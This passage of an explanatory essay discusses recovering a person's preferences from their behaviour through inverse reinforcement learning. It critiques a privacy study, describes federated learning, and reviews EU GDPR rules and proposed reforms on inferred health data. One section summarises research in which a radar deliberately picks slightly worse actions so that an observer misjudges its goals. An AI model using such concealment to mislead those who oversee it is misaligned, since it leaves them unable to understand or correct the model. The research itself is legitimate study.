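*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether private training hides the reward a policy was trained on. The agents had to find a rewarding route to a goal in 24 grid worlds of 25 or 100 squares. The researchers used eight combinations of three RL algorithms and several ways of adding noise, and trained each combination at eight privacy budgets from 0.1 to 10 and once without noise.

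Prakash and colleagues then took the role of an attacker who knows the grid and the complete policy. They used a form of IRL that looks for a small reward under which the policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and measured its distance from the true reward in four ways. If the noise had protected the reward, this distance should have grown as the privacy budget shrank, but it did not for any of the eight combinations. They conclude that a private policy does not make the reward private.

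The same result would appear if the attack recovered little to begin with, and there are signs that this happened. At the strictest budget, the simplest algorithm added noise with a standard deviation of about 2,080 to every update of its value estimates. Unless the rewards were enormous, that much noise should make the policy nearly random, and nobody can recover a reward from a random policy. Yet the error was about the same as without noise. Prakash and colleagues show mixed examples, in which the attack found a barrier in one grid but marked a dead end as rewarding in another. The recovered rewards were also practically identical across repeated runs, which is odd if the training noise differed each time, though a fixed random seed might explain it. Comparing the recovered rewards with random guesses would have shown whether the attack worked.

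Their definition of privacy is also limited because it counts two rewards as adjacent only if the distance between them is at most 1, so the guarantee weakens as the difference between rewards grows. A more basic limit is that a policy that serves its user well has to act on what the user wants. No amount of noise can hide the man's taste for sugar-free sweets from someone who sees his recommendations, unless it also stops the shop from recommending those sweets.

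Prakash and colleagues describe a recommender that might be at risk, though they did not test one. It has a separate policy for each user, trained on that user's ratings. An attacker would need the policy and a model of how the user responds to each page, which is much harder to get than the map of a grid.

### Keeping the log on the phone

Separate policies of this kind are most likely to exist on people's own devices. In *on-device learning*, the phone stores the log and trains the model itself. In a version called *federated learning*, many phones improve a shared model by sending the company proposed changes to it, without sending their logs. The changes can still reveal something about the log, so designers may add noise to the changes or combine them across thousands of users before the company sees any.

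This protects some kinds of behaviour better than others. A shop has to know about the foot cream to deliver it, and a video platform knows which videos it streams. But neither needs to know which items he hesitated over, and his weight of 2.20 can stay on the phone. The phone then needs protecting, because anyone who unlocks it or copies the model may be able to recover the reward.

### Hiding a goal from the observer

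People can also change their behaviour so that an observer estimates their goals poorly, whereas strategic users change theirs to improve their feeds. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and a companion paper, *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022), Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry work out how to degrade the observer's estimate with the least loss of performance.

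The decision-maker is a military radar, and the observer is the target it tracks. The target manoeuvres, watches how the radar adjusts, and tests whether a utility function could explain all the adjustments, much as Hoiles and colleagues did with YouTube commenters. The radar's true utility function normally passes this test by a wide margin. To hide that function, the radar picks slightly worse adjustments, so that the function barely passes the test or fails it.

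The companion paper simulates a radar over 20 rounds, with an observer who sees its choices imperfectly. These are the results when the observer accepts a 10% risk of wrongly rejecting a real utility maximiser:

| Weight the radar puts on concealment | Chance that the true utility fails the test | Radar's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.004 |
| 100 | 36% | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 79% | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.3 |

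Pattanayak and colleagues conclude that a small sacrifice of the radar's utility causes the observer a large error. How small is unclear, because they do not state whether the loss is per round or over all the rounds. With their settings, the radar's maximum utility is about 1.2 per round, or 23 over all the rounds, so a loss of 0.3 could be a quarter of its utility or about 1%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) repeats the claim that small sacrifices are enough, and adds that the search for the best disguise may find only a locally good one.

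In the other paper, the radar hides its limits instead of its goal. In a simulation of 100 rounds, the better the radar concealed its power budget, the further it had to exceed that budget. By the same logic, a shopper who wanted to hide how much he could afford would have to overspend.

To conceal his preference by looking like the customer with a weight of −1.39, the man with diabetes would have to buy from the group 10 times instead of 45, giving up the product he prefers 35 times in 50. The radar can also be designed to fail a specific, known test, whereas the man doesn't know that the shop has a feature for socks and foot cream. Buying some of these things elsewhere with cash would be simpler, and the main drawback would be inconvenience.

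### Does consent to recording cover the conclusions?

Few people will disguise their shopping, so most depend on the law to protect their privacy. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines *profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, preferences or behaviour. Estimating a reward for a named account clearly fits this definition. A company may do so only if it has a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override.

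Consent has to be specific and informed. A customer who lets a shop record his purchases in order to deliver them has not agreed to let it estimate his tastes. He probably has if the shop's notice told him it would use his purchases to predict what he might buy, but even then he has not agreed to let it draw conclusions about his health.

Those conclusions fall under the stricter rules of Article 9, which generally prohibits processing data that reveal health, sexual orientation, political opinions and certain other matters, with exceptions that include explicit consent. In case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 9 also applies when such facts have to be inferred. Lithuania required certain officials to declare their private interests and published part of the declarations online, including the name of the official's spouse or partner. A name is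 not sensitive in itself, but it can reveal sexual orientation "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", as the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran quotes from the case. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* calls this a broad interpretation that extends to any personal data liable to reveal sensitive information indirectly.

An inference from a spouse's name is nearly certain, whereas inferring that the man has diabetes from a weight of 2.20 has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. In October 2024, the Court decided a case closer to his, *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23). It held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will be the one to take them. Socks and sweets are weaker evidence than medicines, and it is unclear how strong the Court would require the evidence to be. Counting every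 statistical hint would make almost any shopping log sensitive data, but counting only explicit labels would let a shop avoid the rule by using the same weight without labelling it "diabetes".

Consent seems a poor tool for this problem, even where the law requires it, because neither the man nor the shop knows what his purchases will predict when he clicks "accept". The GDPR's rights of access and erasure may help him more, because he can use them after the shop has drawn its conclusions. A weight stored with his account is personal data, just as the log is, so an erasure request should cover both, subject to the usual exceptions. His influence on a shared network is a harder case, because it may be impossible to say which parameters count as his data.

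Article 22 also gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing which socks to show him is very unlikely to have such an effect, but refusing him life insurance because of the weight probably would.

### What the EU's data reforms have changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other laws, but it has not yet changed these rules. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains two of the most relevant proposals. One would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. The other would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets.

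The first may make little difference. The EU's data protection authorities called it unnecessary because they had already accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis for training, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The second drew more opposition. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would let sensitive data stay in AI systems where removing them would be disproportionate, and would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data.

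The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, have since dropped some of the Commission's ideas. An early compromise text removed proposed changes to the definition of personal data and to Article 22, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and on 17 November *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site Netzpolitik, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

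If the Article 9 exception becomes law in the form that EDRi described, whether a company must delete what it has inferred will depend largely on where the inference is kept. The man's weight of 2.20 is one number stored with his account, so the shop could hardly call deleting it disproportionate. But if his purchases also helped to train a shared network, the shop could argue that removing their influence would require retraining the network.
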